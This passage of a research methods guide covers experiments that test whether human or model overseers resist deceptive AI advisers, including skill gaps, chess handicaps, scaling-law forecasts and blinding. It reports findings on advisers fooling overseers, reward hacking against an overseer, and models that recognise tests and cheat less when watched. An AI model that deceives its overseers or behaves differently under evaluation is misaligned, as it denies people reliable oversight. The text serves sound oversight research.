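The team should report the adviser's success rate when arguing for falsehoods separately. No one could tell from GPT-4's overall accuracy of 80% as a single adviser that its lies were failing. If an adviser is far more convincing when it is right, the team should look for refusals and concessions in the transcripts and report how many it found. Silently dropping those sessions would hide the problem, and counting them as ordinary wins would exaggerate the method's success.

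The team should also report whether the adversary's success rate is still rising with more effort. If the overseer loses more often with 16 attempts per argument than with 4, the adversary has not reached its limit, and a win for the overseer applies only to the amount of effort the team tried. If the success rate levels off, that is better evidence that the adversary is near its limit, but it can still mislead. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's persuasiveness levelled off after 16 attempts, but their 32-attempt version also used a setting that made the text more random, which may have hidden a further gain. The team can also miss rare successes. If one argument in a hundred would fool the overseer, 16 attempts have only a 15% chance of including one.

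Some AI safety researchers have proposed a more demanding standard: judge an oversight method by the worst result that a dedicated opposing team can get past it. The team knows the method and tries to build an adviser whose bad work the overseer approves. The experimenters need another way to tell that the work is bad, such as information they withhold from the overseer.

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* tested a small version with a word game. A model gave a clue, and a simple program guessed words from it, scoring a point for each good word until it hit a bad one. An overseer designed to ignore two of the four bad words estimated the score. When the model was trained only to raise this overseer's estimate, its clues scored 2.78 on average, while the overseer estimated 4.22. With an added reward for fooling the overseer, the true score fell to 1.73, but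 the overseer's estimate fell only to 4.00. When a second model pointed out bad words that the overseer might have missed, the same added reward made almost no difference (2.95 without it, 2.87 with it).

However, a simple search was a stronger adversary than the trained model. It sampled several clues and kept the one with the highest adversarial reward, which lowered the true score against the careless overseer to 1.12.

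## Setting the skill gap and standing in for a superhuman adversary

Even an adversary doing its best is only as capable as the people or models available today. To learn about more capable systems, a designer has to create a skill gap that resembles a future one, usually by limiting the overseer or giving the adviser an advantage. Each method reproduces some features of a superhuman adviser and misses others.

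### Ways to create a gap

Hiding a text from the overseer, as in the science fiction debates, creates a gap that is large and easy to measure. The overseer depends on the advisers for facts, as people may depend on future AI systems. But the overseer reasons as well as the advisers, and a single quotation can settle a dispute. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that debate's advantage over a single adviser shrinks when the overseer can see the text, which suggests that part of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than from better checking.

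Carro and colleagues argue that the skill gap should ideally come from several abilities at once, because future systems will probably exceed people in reasoning and creativity as well as factual knowledge. Pairing an expert with a layperson comes closer to this. The layperson may lack the concepts needed to follow an explanation, so quotations are much less useful as evidence. However, the expert thinks at human speed and makes human mistakes, and the layperson learns during a long experiment, which narrows the gap.

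A team can run thousands of games at many sizes of skill gap by pairing a large AI model with a small one that stands in for a human overseer, as Kenton and colleagues did. The method's weakness is that small models do not react to arguments as people do. The kind of debate that improved people's answers in the study by Carro and colleagues made Claude Sonnet 4's slightly worse.

Carro and colleagues varied only the overseer, so a change in the adviser can't explain their results. They did not report the adviser's own accuracy, reasoning that a test of knowledge does not measure the skill of defending a falsehood, which requires the adviser to argue consistently against its own knowledge and construct evidence.

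A designer can also give one side more time or better tools. The developer of KataGo, a Go program, gave an example in the LessWrong discussion of *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*. In some of KataGo's training games, one side can search up to eight times as many continuations as the other, and both sides are given this information. The stronger side learns to steer towards positions where the weaker side is likely to go wrong, while the weaker side learns to keep positions simple. Because one neural network plays both sides, a trick that works too well soon stops working, which pushes the program towards general ways of exploiting the advantage.

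A designer can easily adjust the adviser's extra time in small steps, and later give the overseer the same amount to see whether the gap closes. But if it does close, the overseer could have reached the adviser's insights alone with more time, which might not be true of a superhuman adviser's insights. Tools can widen the gap further, but an adviser may be unable to explain a tool's answer, which was Zane's objection to engines.

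### Chess engines that give up pieces

Removing some of a superhuman chess engine's pieces can make a game against a person competitive. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal tried this against Stockfish 14, which is rated about 3549. The blogger estimated their own rating at 1100, which would give them one chance in 1.3 million of winning a game with no pieces removed.

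When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, Stockfish won two games and lost two. Without a rook, it won about 20 games in a row before titotal drew one, and titotal needed about 30 more games to win. titotal avoided large mistakes and exchanged pieces at every opportunity, since an extra queen matters more when few other pieces are left.

Readers objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. It chooses the moves that would work best against perfect play, so it isn't designed to set traps that a perfect player would avoid. Leela Chess Zero, another engine, now has versions trained to play with missing pieces against a model of human play. In March 2025 the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs these versions, estimated that a player needs a blitz rating of about 2550 on the chess site Lichess to break even when Leela starts without its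 queen. titotal had a Lichess blitz rating of 1200 and beat Stockfish easily with the same advantage. titotal did not play Stockfish at blitz speed, so part of the difference is due to time, but most of it probably comes from Leela's training.

An engine's rating in even games is therefore a poor guide to how well it exploits a weaker player's mistakes. Likewise, an overseer who beats an adviser with no practice at misleading people may have faced the equivalent of Stockfish playing without a queen. The same overseer could do much worse against an adviser trained on human errors.

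Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a stricter test, with prize money and 90 minutes per player plus 30 seconds a move. In 31 games without a rook, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, a score of 71%. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166. By the Elo formula, Leela performed about 155 points above that, like a player rated 2321 with all their pieces. Everyone who beat Leela at rook odds had an accuracy of at least 97% by Stockfish's measure, while some players with 90 to 92% lost. Those players mostly lost their advantage gradually through small mistakes.

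With the handicap unchanged, humans also do better with more time. In blitz games against some of the world's best players, Leela played without a rook and performed at 2909, about 600 points better than in Jerusalem. Leela played quickly in both cases, so the longer games in Jerusalem mainly gave the humans more time to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that in three-minute games where Leela gave up a queen for a knight, it performed over 100 points better when its opponents did not get an extra second per move. With the extra second, only one titled player, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, finished ahead of it, winning 20 games and losing 14.

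### What a handicap measures

A handicap can show how large an advantage the weaker side needs to break even against a given opponent and time limit. In titotal's games, a two-bishop handicap offset a rating gap of almost 2,450 points. This figure does not carry over to other players, because the value of a piece in rating points depends on the players. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimated that a player rated 2400 can give up a knight and break even against one rated 1800, which makes the knight worth 600 points. Between players rated 1100 and 900 it is worth only 200, and between typical eight-year-olds perhaps 50, because they so often lose pieces by accident.

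The estimate can also depend on who chooses to play. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* sorted games on Lichess by handicap, human rating and time limit, and estimated Leela's strength as the rating at which people win half their games. The author suspected these estimates were a couple of hundred points too high. People who win consistently may stop or choose a harder handicap, while those who lose keep trying. Leela's fast play may also encourage its opponents to rush. One person who played over a thousand games caused a visible spike in the results for players rated 1400 to 1499. An experimenter can avoid these problems by assigning handicaps and fixing the number of games in advance.

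More importantly, handicap chess involves no advice. Leela's moves are all visible, and the human never has to decide whether to believe a claim. Missing pieces are less like a gap in understanding than like the restrictions a company might place on an untrusted AI, such as limits on its access to computers. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* considers this comparison but doubts that it would settle disagreements about such restrictions. It considers the harder problem to be telling good research from research by an AI trained to make its work look good, and a game against Leela requires nothing similar.

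Handicaps may be more useful for adjusting the baseline opponent in an experiment with advisers. Leela constantly sets traps, which the weak programs in the deception chess games rarely do. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) describes a series of handicaps ranging from a single knight to a queen and two rooks. A team could find the handicap at which an overseer without advice wins as often as they lose, then test whether honest or deceptive advice raises or lowers it.

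### Why one gap size is not enough

We can't tell from the success rate at one gap size how quickly success falls as the gap grows. Suppose that two oversight methods both succeed 70% of the time when the adversary is 200 points more capable than the overseer. By the Elo formula, the overseer then has a 147-point advantage in the oversight task itself. Each further 100 points of adversary capability reduces that advantage by 50 points with method A and by 150 points with method B.

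| Adversary's lead in general ability | Method A succeeds | Method B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 81% | 93% |
| 200 points | 70% | 70% |
| 600 points | 42% | 7% |

A team that tested only equally capable models would choose B, and one that tested only the 200-point gap would see no difference, but B would be a very bad choice at a 600-point gap.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found this kind of reversal in practice. In its method, two advisers work through their disagreement step by step and present the overseer with a consensus. With GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 as the advisers throughout, the method beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest overseer but trailed it by 3.7% and 2.8% with stronger ones. The paper suggests that weak overseers find it easier to verify an agreed answer than to decide between sophisticated opposing arguments, while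 stronger overseers learn something from the conflict.

These results come from one pair of advisers. The team left out a second pair because the overseers' abilities did not vary significantly there. Still, a study with only one of these overseers could have recommended either method, depending on which overseer it used.

It takes at least three gap sizes to show whether results change linearly with the gap. A useful set would include one where the adviser and overseer are equally skilled, since a method that fails there has a problem other than the gap.

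### Separate ratings for oversight and deception

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured such slopes with more than a dozen language models. They had the models play oversight games in both roles and recorded how often each overseer beat each adversary. They used these results to calculate two Elo ratings for every model in each game, one for oversight and one for deception. To measure general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

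They expected each game rating E to depend on general ability g as follows:

E(g) = E₁ if g ≤ g₁

E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g₁ < g < g₂

E(g) = E₂ if g ≥ g₂

Below g₁ the model can't play the game competently, so small improvements in general ability make no difference. Above g₂ it plays as well as the game allows, like a perfect player of noughts and crosses. Between these plateaus, each point of general ability adds α points of skill. Engels and colleagues saw both plateaus in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. For the oversight games, they used a statistical criterion to decide whether the data justified fitting a plateau or only a straight line.

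One of these games was Mafia, in which five villagers, acting as the overseers, try to identify a hidden Mafia member. The Mafia member removes a villager each night, and all the players vote each day to remove a suspect. The oversight and adversary ratings both rose roughly in a straight line with general ability, but the oversight rating rose faster, so the villagers should win more often if overseers and adversaries improve together.

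In debate, overseers' ratings rose with general ability while debaters' ratings stayed flat. Engels and colleagues call this promising because it suggests that a specialised overseer might cope with extremely persuasive advisers. But the two debaters were always equally capable, so the result does not show what would happen if only the liar improved. The pattern also varied across the four question sets, and on one of them neither rating changed much.

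The paper's best-known figures are forecast success rates for nested oversight, 51.7% for debate and 13.5% for Mafia, when the adversary is 400 points above the overseer in general ability. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, until the chain reaches the target. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with an 80% chance each would all succeed only 51% of the time. For each game, Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps, from 1 to 20.

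### Testing the extrapolation

The models that Engels and colleagues tested had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, so no gap in the data is wider than 274 points. A gap of 400 points can be divided into two steps of 200, each within that width, but at least one model in the chain must still fall outside the tested range. Engels and colleagues assumed that the fitted lines continue without a plateau.

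The forecasts also need comparing with chance. An overseer who picks a side at random wins half of all debates, so 51.7% is barely better than tossing a coin. Engels and colleagues write that random players almost never win the other games, but this does not hold for Mafia under their rules. Suppose the villagers ignored the discussion and removed someone by lot each day. If the game begins with a night, five players remain on the first day and three on the second, so the villagers catch the Mafia member with probability

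1/5 + (4/5 × 1/3) = 0.47.

If the game begins with a day, villagers who draw lots win with probability 0.38. A single step of oversight was one of the options, so the fitted lines must give it a success rate of no more than 13.5%, about a third of what drawing lots would achieve. The straight lines have no floor at the chance rate, so at large skill gaps they can predict worse results than overseers would get by choosing at random.

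The more dangerous error is in the other direction. If the tested adversaries are all on their lower plateau, their deception rating looks flat even as their general ability varies. Suppose the overseer wins 80% of games across the tested range, an advantage of 241 points. A designer who extends the flat line would predict 80% for stronger adversaries too. But if deception starts to improve just beyond that range, a 400-point gain in the adversary's deception rating would cut the overseer's win rate to 29%. The designer would have no warning, because no statistical criterion can detect a bend outside the tested range.

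An undetected limit on the overseer's skill has the same effect. In games where oversight improves faster than deception, such as Mafia, the optimistic forecast holds only if overseers keep improving. Human overseers will not improve much just because AI systems do. With human overseers, the slope of the deception rating matters most, and a steep oversight slope helps only if people can safely delegate oversight to a stronger model.

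If deception had a ceiling, the forecast would be too pessimistic, because further ability beyond it would not help the adversary. Designers should be careful about assuming such a ceiling. Kaufman, quoted in the discussion of *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, said that Leela's handicap versions had repeatedly exceeded what people took to be the limits.

A team can test its own lines by fitting them without the strongest models and then predicting those models' results. The models of 2026 are much more capable than those in this study, so researchers could now check the 2025 lines well beyond their original range. They should also train the adversaries to deceive, because Engels and colleagues only prompted theirs, which may have kept some on the lower plateau.

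### Measuring the gap without deception

One LessWrong commenter on the chess experiments estimated that chess has about ten distinguishable levels of skill. Ratings run from roughly 800 to 3500, and a 300-point difference is enough to tell two players apart reasonably well, since it gives the stronger player an expected score of 85%.

A game with ten skill levels may have very few on a single move. If a game consisted of 30 equally important, independent moves, the commenter calculated, one move would have about 10/√30, or 1.8, levels. A person could then almost never tell which of two engines was better from one recommendation each. If instead a few moves decide the game and most hardly matter, the engines would usually be indistinguishable, but on a decisive move they would be nearly as easy to tell apart as over a whole game.

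The commenter proposed measuring this before adding any deception. A player first plays a series of games with advice from one engine of about their own strength, then with progressively stronger ones. This shows what rating the player and engine achieve together. Next, the player gets advice from two engines without knowing which is better. In one version the player sees only each engine's top move and its evaluation, and in another the player sees each engine's predicted continuations. In a third, the player can use the engines freely, even playing them against each other.

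The result should fall between the player's rating with the worse engine alone and with the better one alone. A team could express it as

(rating with both − rating with the worse) / (rating with the better − rating with the worse).

A player who reaches a rating of 1500 with the worse engine, 1900 with the better one and 1800 with both has kept 75% of the better engine's advantage. A player who only guesses between the engines might keep about half, or almost none if one bad move tends to lose the game.

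Repeating this with different pairs would show whether equal rating gaps are equally hard to judge. The overseer in the first deception chess game was rated about 700 points below the advisers, roughly the gap between Magnus Carlsen, at 2853, and Stockfish 14. The two gaps may not be equivalent. The commenter wondered whether people could tell 1800 from 2100 more easily than 2700 from 3300, and whether there is a level above which they can only guess. People might even prefer the worse engine because its moves are closer to what they would have chosen.

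The measurements would be approximate, because strong players draw more often, weak engines make mistakes unlike a human's, and ratings far above human level are hard to calibrate. The commenter did not plan to run the experiment and doubted that any result would change minds about the larger questions of AI risk. The experiment would still give designers a baseline. If overseers can't tell two honest advisers apart at some skill gap, they are unlikely to notice a lie that does no more harm than an honest adviser's ordinary error, though they might notice a large and obvious one.

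### The critic's advantage

The skill gap between critic and overseer matters as well as the gap between adviser and overseer. In the five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, debate helped only where the critic judged solutions better than the overseer could alone and the overseer checked the critic's claims.

The pairings can be placed on a common scale by turning each model's rate of solving the problems alone into odds:

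gap in points = 400 × log₁₀(adviser's odds / overseer's odds).

This treats each problem as an opponent in the Elo formula. It is exact only if all the problems are equally hard, so the figures below are rough.

| Adviser / overseer | Problems solved alone | Gap in points | Correct verdicts checked, consultancy / debate | Did debate help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | 70 | 99% / 98% | Yes |
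| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | 427 | 88% / 91% | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | 231 | 100% / 100% | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | 65 | 82% / 31% | No |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | 95 | 67% / 53% | No |

The first and fourth pairings have almost the same gap in solving ability, but debate helped only in the first. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the overseer at recognising wrong solutions, or better by less than a percentage point. These overseers also did less checking after the critic's input. In the other three pairings, the overseer's final verdicts were within three macro-F1 points of the critic's.

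Elasky and colleagues also tried a more obvious explanation, that debate helps when a model is better at checking solutions than at producing them. Every adviser model was better at checking, including the two whose debates gave no benefit, so this could not explain the difference.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The two conditions always held or failed together, so we can't tell from these results whether one would be enough. Two of the three successes were on the logic puzzles, where the overseers had much more trouble solving the problems themselves, and general ability might explain part of the pattern. The rates of checking come from a review of the transcripts, which covered only a sample for some pairings.

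In an adversarial experiment, the honest adviser would have to recognise the adversary's errors better than the overseer can. A wider skill gap can help, because a more capable honest adviser finds more errors. It can also hurt, if the overseer can no longer follow the honest adviser's objections and stops checking them. A team should therefore measure the honest adviser's judgement and the overseer's checking at every gap size, and test the honest adviser on errors that the adversary chose to hide.

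### Reporting the gap

A team should report how well the overseer and each adviser do alone on the same questions, with the same time limits and tools as in the experiment, so that others can compare results. The formula above turns those rates into a gap in points. In the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, unaided people scored 57.2% on the exam questions and experts an estimated 90%, a gap of about 330 points. The true gap in knowledge was probably larger, because guessing on multiple-choice questions raises low scores more than high ones. If an adviser gets every question right, the formula gives no finite answer, and the team should report the raw scores and say that the questions were too easy to measure the gap.

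The team should also say what the gap consists of. A 300-point gap may call for different oversight methods depending on whether it comes from a hidden text or from a difference in reasoning. The team should measure deceptive skill separately, because advisers with the same knowledge can differ greatly in how well they lie.

The main result should be the success rate at each gap size, alongside the chance rate, with the slope and its uncertainty. Any forecast for a more capable adversary should include how far it extrapolates beyond the largest gap and the strongest model tested. A later team with stronger models can check a claim such as "The overseer won 70% of games at gaps of up to 250 points, and we predict 50% at 400."

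## Deciding what each participant is told

Two experiments with the same adversary and the same skill gap can give very different results if their participants know different things. If a designer tells the overseer something useful that real overseers would not know, a win is weaker evidence that the method would work in practice, and a loss is stronger evidence that it would not.

| What the overseer knows | Effect on a win | Effect on a loss |
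|---|---|---|
| Which adviser is lying | No evidence about detecting lies | Suggests that the task was too hard or the honest adviser explained it badly |
| How many advisers are lying | Weaker, because the overseer knows whether to trust a majority | Stronger |
| How often advisers lie | Weaker if the rate is higher than in real use, because the overseer is more alert | Stronger |
| How strong the baseline opponent is | Weaker, because the overseer knows when advice is worth the risk | Stronger |
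| Whether the adviser is human | Depends on whether the overseer trusts people or AI more | Also depends on this |
| Which condition this is | Weaker, because the overseer may try harder in the condition the team hopes will succeed | Stronger |
| Whether earlier answers were right | Weaker against an adviser who lies from the start, stronger against one who is honest at first | The reverse |

How an overseer should interpret agreement between advisers depends on how many of them are lying. If two of three advisers are lying, agreement between two of them is a reason for suspicion. But an overseer who believes there is only one liar, as one of the chess players did, will find that agreement reassuring.

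How much an overseer should trust an adviser depends on the opponent's strength. In the earlier Elo example, obeying a single adviser was the better choice against the stronger opponent if the adviser was more than 29% likely to be honest, but against the weaker opponent the threshold was 71%. An overseer who knows only that the two opponents are equally likely should obey if the adviser is more than 50% likely to be honest. If that likelihood is 60%, this overseer will obey against both opponents, which is a mistake against the weaker one. Some losses to the weaker opponent would then result from missing information rather than poor judgement of the advice.

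Designers also have to decide what the advisers know about each other. In the first deception chess game, the honest adviser knew that the other two were lying. One of the liars suggested a king move that everyone else thought was terrible, then kept suggesting it, because an honest adviser would not have given way to two known liars. If the honest adviser had not known that the others were lying, the liar could have backed down without looking suspicious.

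The organiser should also know as little as possible. Zane organised that game and was also one of the advisers, so someone else drew the roles and privately told each adviser theirs. Anyone who later judges the transcripts should not know which condition each came from.

### Leaks and checks

Keeping these facts from participants is called blinding, but participants often find them out anyway. Michael and colleagues released both debaters' statements together, which hides how long the liar took. That does not work with a single adviser, so a designer would need a fixed waiting time instead. The team also hid participants' names from one another until everyone had filled in a feedback form. They did not let anyone judge two questions about the same story, because the first session would have revealed part of the text.

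Hiding that an adviser is an AI is harder. In the last of four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with either GPT-5 or another participant. The researchers called both "an advisor" and slowed the AI down, so the typical gap between messages was 30 seconds for the AI and 32 for people. Even so, 94% of those who had talked to the AI recognised it as one, probably because its messages were about four times as long. Those who had talked to a person could not tell, and 53% of them thought their adviser was an AI.

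Across all conversations in that experiment, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. Some of this gap could come from people's attitudes to AI rather than from better arguments. Only nine people mistook the AI for a person, too few to show whether recognising it made a difference. Limiting message length would make the AI harder to recognise but might also make it less persuasive, as a similar limit did in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues. A designer may therefore have to choose between keeping participants blind to which adviser is the AI and testing the AI at its most persuasive.

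A team can check whether blinding worked by asking participants what they think the adviser wanted before revealing it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) did this with 488 people who had asked an AI with a hidden, harmful aim for advice on a topic such as managing money. For 238 of them, the chat window labelled manipulative messages and explained the AI's hidden aims, starting after its third reply. People without these labels moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the AI was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for people with them.

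In interviews before the main study, the 12 participants often recognised the AI's intentions without help, so Smith and colleagues made the AI subtler. If they had kept the first version, people without labels might have resisted it too, and the labels would have seemed nearly useless.

Smith and colleagues asked participants about the AI's aims only for exploratory analysis and did not report the answers. Other results suggest that most people without labels did not realise what the AI was doing. Before learning the truth, they rated their trust in its good intentions at 5.0 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for people with labels. Afterwards, they were more likely than people with labels to say that its aim was news to them. But the average trust ratings can't show how many people had guessed.

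A team should ask all participants whether they thought their adviser was steering them, including those who had an honest one, because some people suspect any AI. If 30% of those with an adversary say yes, and 25% of those with an honest adviser do too, the adversary's behaviour raised little extra suspicion. The team should also ask what made people suspicious, because spotting a bad argument is the skill the experiment is meant to measure, while noticing that the adversary takes longer to reply is a leak in the design. Excluding everyone who guessed correctly would remove some of the best overseers and make the adversary look stronger than it was.

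People can also notice an adviser is unreliable without realising it is deceptive. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, some participants' adviser got four questions in a row wrong, and they saw the right answer each time. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated the chance that it was making honest mistakes at 5.7 and the chance that someone had instructed it to mislead them at 5.9.

### How often advisers lie

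The overseers in the science fiction debates knew that a single adviser had an even chance of lying. Deceptive advisers may be much rarer in everyday use, and the same evidence would then justify less suspicion. Suppose a certain kind of evasive answer appears in 60% of conversations with liars and 10% of conversations with honest advisers. If half of all advisers lie, an adviser who gives such an answer is 86% likely to be lying. If one in a hundred lies, the probability is only 6%. An overseer who reasons perfectly would reject the adviser in the first case and probably keep trusting it in the second, so a high success rate when half of advisers lie may not carry over to settings where few do.

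In the chess proposal by Miller and colleagues, the player knows the rate of deception. An experiment on people who do not expect deception should withhold that rate and include enough honest advisers that participants don't start to suspect every one they meet.

*LLM Wardens* used such a mixture in a preregistered study of 120 people recruited online. Each person chatted with an AI about four decisions: which of two candidates to hire, which files to let a coding assistant use, which business strategy to present to a board, and which of three funds to invest in. The AI was honest in two of these scenarios, chosen at random, and in the other two it had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired. Some participants also received private warnings from the warden, a weaker model than the adversary.

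The adversary got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time without warnings and 30.4% with them. The drop was 45 percentage points in the investment scenario, 39 in file access, 38 in the board meeting and 19 in hiring, where it was not statistically significant. Giving the adversary a profile of the participant's personality and knowledge made no significant difference in any scenario.

Warnings also lowered the honest AI's success rate by an average of 8.6 points. In the hiring scenario, the warden often mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the participant. In the file access scenario, people became less willing to give the honest assistant access to a folder, but they usually offered it specific files instead, so the drop in success rate probably overstates the harm. In the board scenario, however, warnings moved people towards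 the better choice.

These figures show roughly how common adversaries must be before warnings do more good than harm. Let p be the share of advisers that are adversarial. Warnings prevent 0.350 bad decisions per conversation with an adversary and cause 0.086 per conversation with an honest adviser. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, warnings are worthwhile when

0.350p > 0.086(1 − p),

which means p > 0.086/0.436, or about 20%. If giving in to an adversary costs ten times as much as rejecting good advice, the break-even point falls to 2.4%.

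The 20% figure is rough because the 120 participants had only 240 conversations with honest AIs, or about 120 per group if the groups were similar in size. The break-even point would be 8% if warnings actually lowered honest AIs' success by 3 points, and 30% if they lowered it by 15. In a larger simulation with language models in place of the human participants, warnings lowered the adversary's success by 22.3 points and the honest agent's by 14.8, which puts the break-even point at 40%.

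The calculation also assumes that people react to warnings the same way whatever the rate of deception. If only one adviser in a hundred were adversarial, most warnings would probably be false alarms, and people might learn to ignore them. An experiment in which half the advisers are adversarial can't test this.

Participants also learned from the warnings that manipulation was possible. The two groups therefore differed in suspicion as well as in the advice they received, and part of the benefit could have come from suspicion alone. A third group given only a general notice at the start would have helped separate these effects. In the simulations, the adversary succeeded 23 points less often when the warden could explain its concerns than when it could only send a fixed notice of risk. This suggests that the content of the warnings matters, but the simulated participants followed the warden's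 advice much more closely than people did.

### Whether earlier answers were right

In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues tested what happens when people learn whether their adviser was right. The 420 students first answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then received advice on five of them, either in a conversation with GPT-4.5 or as a one-line hint. On the first four of these five questions, the adviser was either always right or always wrong. Half of the students saw the correct answer after each question.

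On the fifth question, the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. The researchers chose a question that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, 95% on average. "Helpful" and "unhelpful" therefore describe the adviser's record on the first four questions, and anyone who followed its advice on the fifth was misled. These were the results for students who had conversations:

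| Adviser's record | Followed wrong advice, with feedback | Followed wrong advice, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful (right four times) | 67% | 38% |
| Unhelpful (wrong four times) | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the difference between helpful and unhelpful advisers was not statistically significant. Each percentage comes from around 50 people, so it could be off by about 14 points.

Feedback protected people from an adviser that lied from the start, but seems to have made them more vulnerable to one that earned their trust first. If a team gives feedback and has its adversary lie every time, its overseers will win often (79% of the time in this case), and the team may conclude that they are good at resisting deception. The same overseers would have won only 33% of the time against an adversary that waited before lying. A designer who gives feedback should therefore let the adversary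 choose when to start lying.

Participants mostly trusted the adviser from the start. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, the last question was one the participant had been unsure about. Participants adopted the adviser's answer to it about 90% of the time, whatever the adviser's record. They rated the unhelpful adviser as wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 against 3.0 out of 7) but followed it just as much. Evidence from a questionnaire that people have become suspicious is therefore not enough to show that they would act on their suspicion.

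Michael and colleagues gave their overseers feedback because they wanted to see how well debate works when everyone plays as well as possible. Feedback suits that goal, but it is unsuitable for testing how debate would work for people who get none.

### When the AI adversary recognises the test

An AI adversary is a participant too, and its instructions often reveal that it is in an experiment. Jones and colleagues told GPT-4.5 that the participants had agreed to be deceived for a time and would learn the truth afterwards. The adversary's instructions in *LLM Wardens* describe the conversation as a "social interaction exercise". This information may make a model less likely to refuse, but it also suggests to the model that nobody will really be harmed.

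If the experiment only measures how well a model can deceive when told to, the model may not need to be blinded. It may still try less hard, or in a different way, when it thinks it is being tested. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model that recognises a test may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because its actions have no real consequences, and either can mislead evaluators.

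Current models can often tell when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from ordinary ones much better than chance in every model. In June 2026, Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within months. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

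The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several experiments in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning to add or remove the thought that it was in a test. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that this changed how often models acted covertly, while Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects on open-weight models' answers. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so searching its reasoning for mentions of testing will miss some cases.

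Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving the results substantially in opposite directions. This suggests that in an oversight experiment, the purpose given in the adversary's instructions may affect its behaviour more than being told that it is in an experiment.

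A newer model may react differently to being told that a task is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment using a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The result is tentative and comes from a single task, but it shows why a check on one model may not hold for its successor.

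*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's reviewers linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

If the adversary holds back when it recognises a test, some of the overseer's wins are unearned. In the earlier example with a strong adversary, unearned wins in 30% of games halved the weight of a win. If the adversary deceives more freely because it knows that nothing is at stake, a loss may make the danger look greater than it is.

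A team can measure part of this problem before the main experiment by running the same adversary against overseers who don't have the method. The team gives the adversary a sentence naming the experiment and its purpose in only one of two versions, then compares how often it succeeds in each. A large difference would show that the adversary's effort depends on what it believes. A small difference would be less conclusive, since the adversary may have recognised the test in both versions.

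### Consent and debriefing

Researchers can hide a lot from participants without lying to them. In the science fiction debates, the overseers knew the rules and the odds, and the only thing hidden from them was who was lying. This design is the easiest to justify, and it suits any question about people who know their adviser may be deceptive. Researchers need to mislead participants about the experiment itself only to study how people behave when they expect honest advice.

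Even then, participants can agree to some deception beforehand. Jones and colleagues told participants in the consent form that the study required some deception and that they would get a full explanation later. They also warned in the instructions that the adviser might not always be correct. A warning like this probably makes people more careful, which makes the losses in that study more worrying. Wins by participants who were warned are also weaker evidence about people who haven't been.

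Debriefing should correct false beliefs as well as reveal the deception. Jones and colleagues gave each participant a list of the questions they had answered, with the correct answers, and a contact address for any concerns. In *LLM Wardens*, participants learned how the study worked and could then withdraw their data, a choice they could not fully make at the start. An internal ethics review had approved the study's design.

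Smith and colleagues debriefed participants in two stages. They first told participants that the AI had been manipulative and what its goal was, then asked them to rate its advice again before giving the full explanation. Ratings of the advice fell in both groups. But participants had last rated the belief itself before the debriefing, so the study does not show whether learning the truth undid the 15-point shift. A team that changes people's beliefs should measure those beliefs again after the debriefing, and ideally some weeks later.

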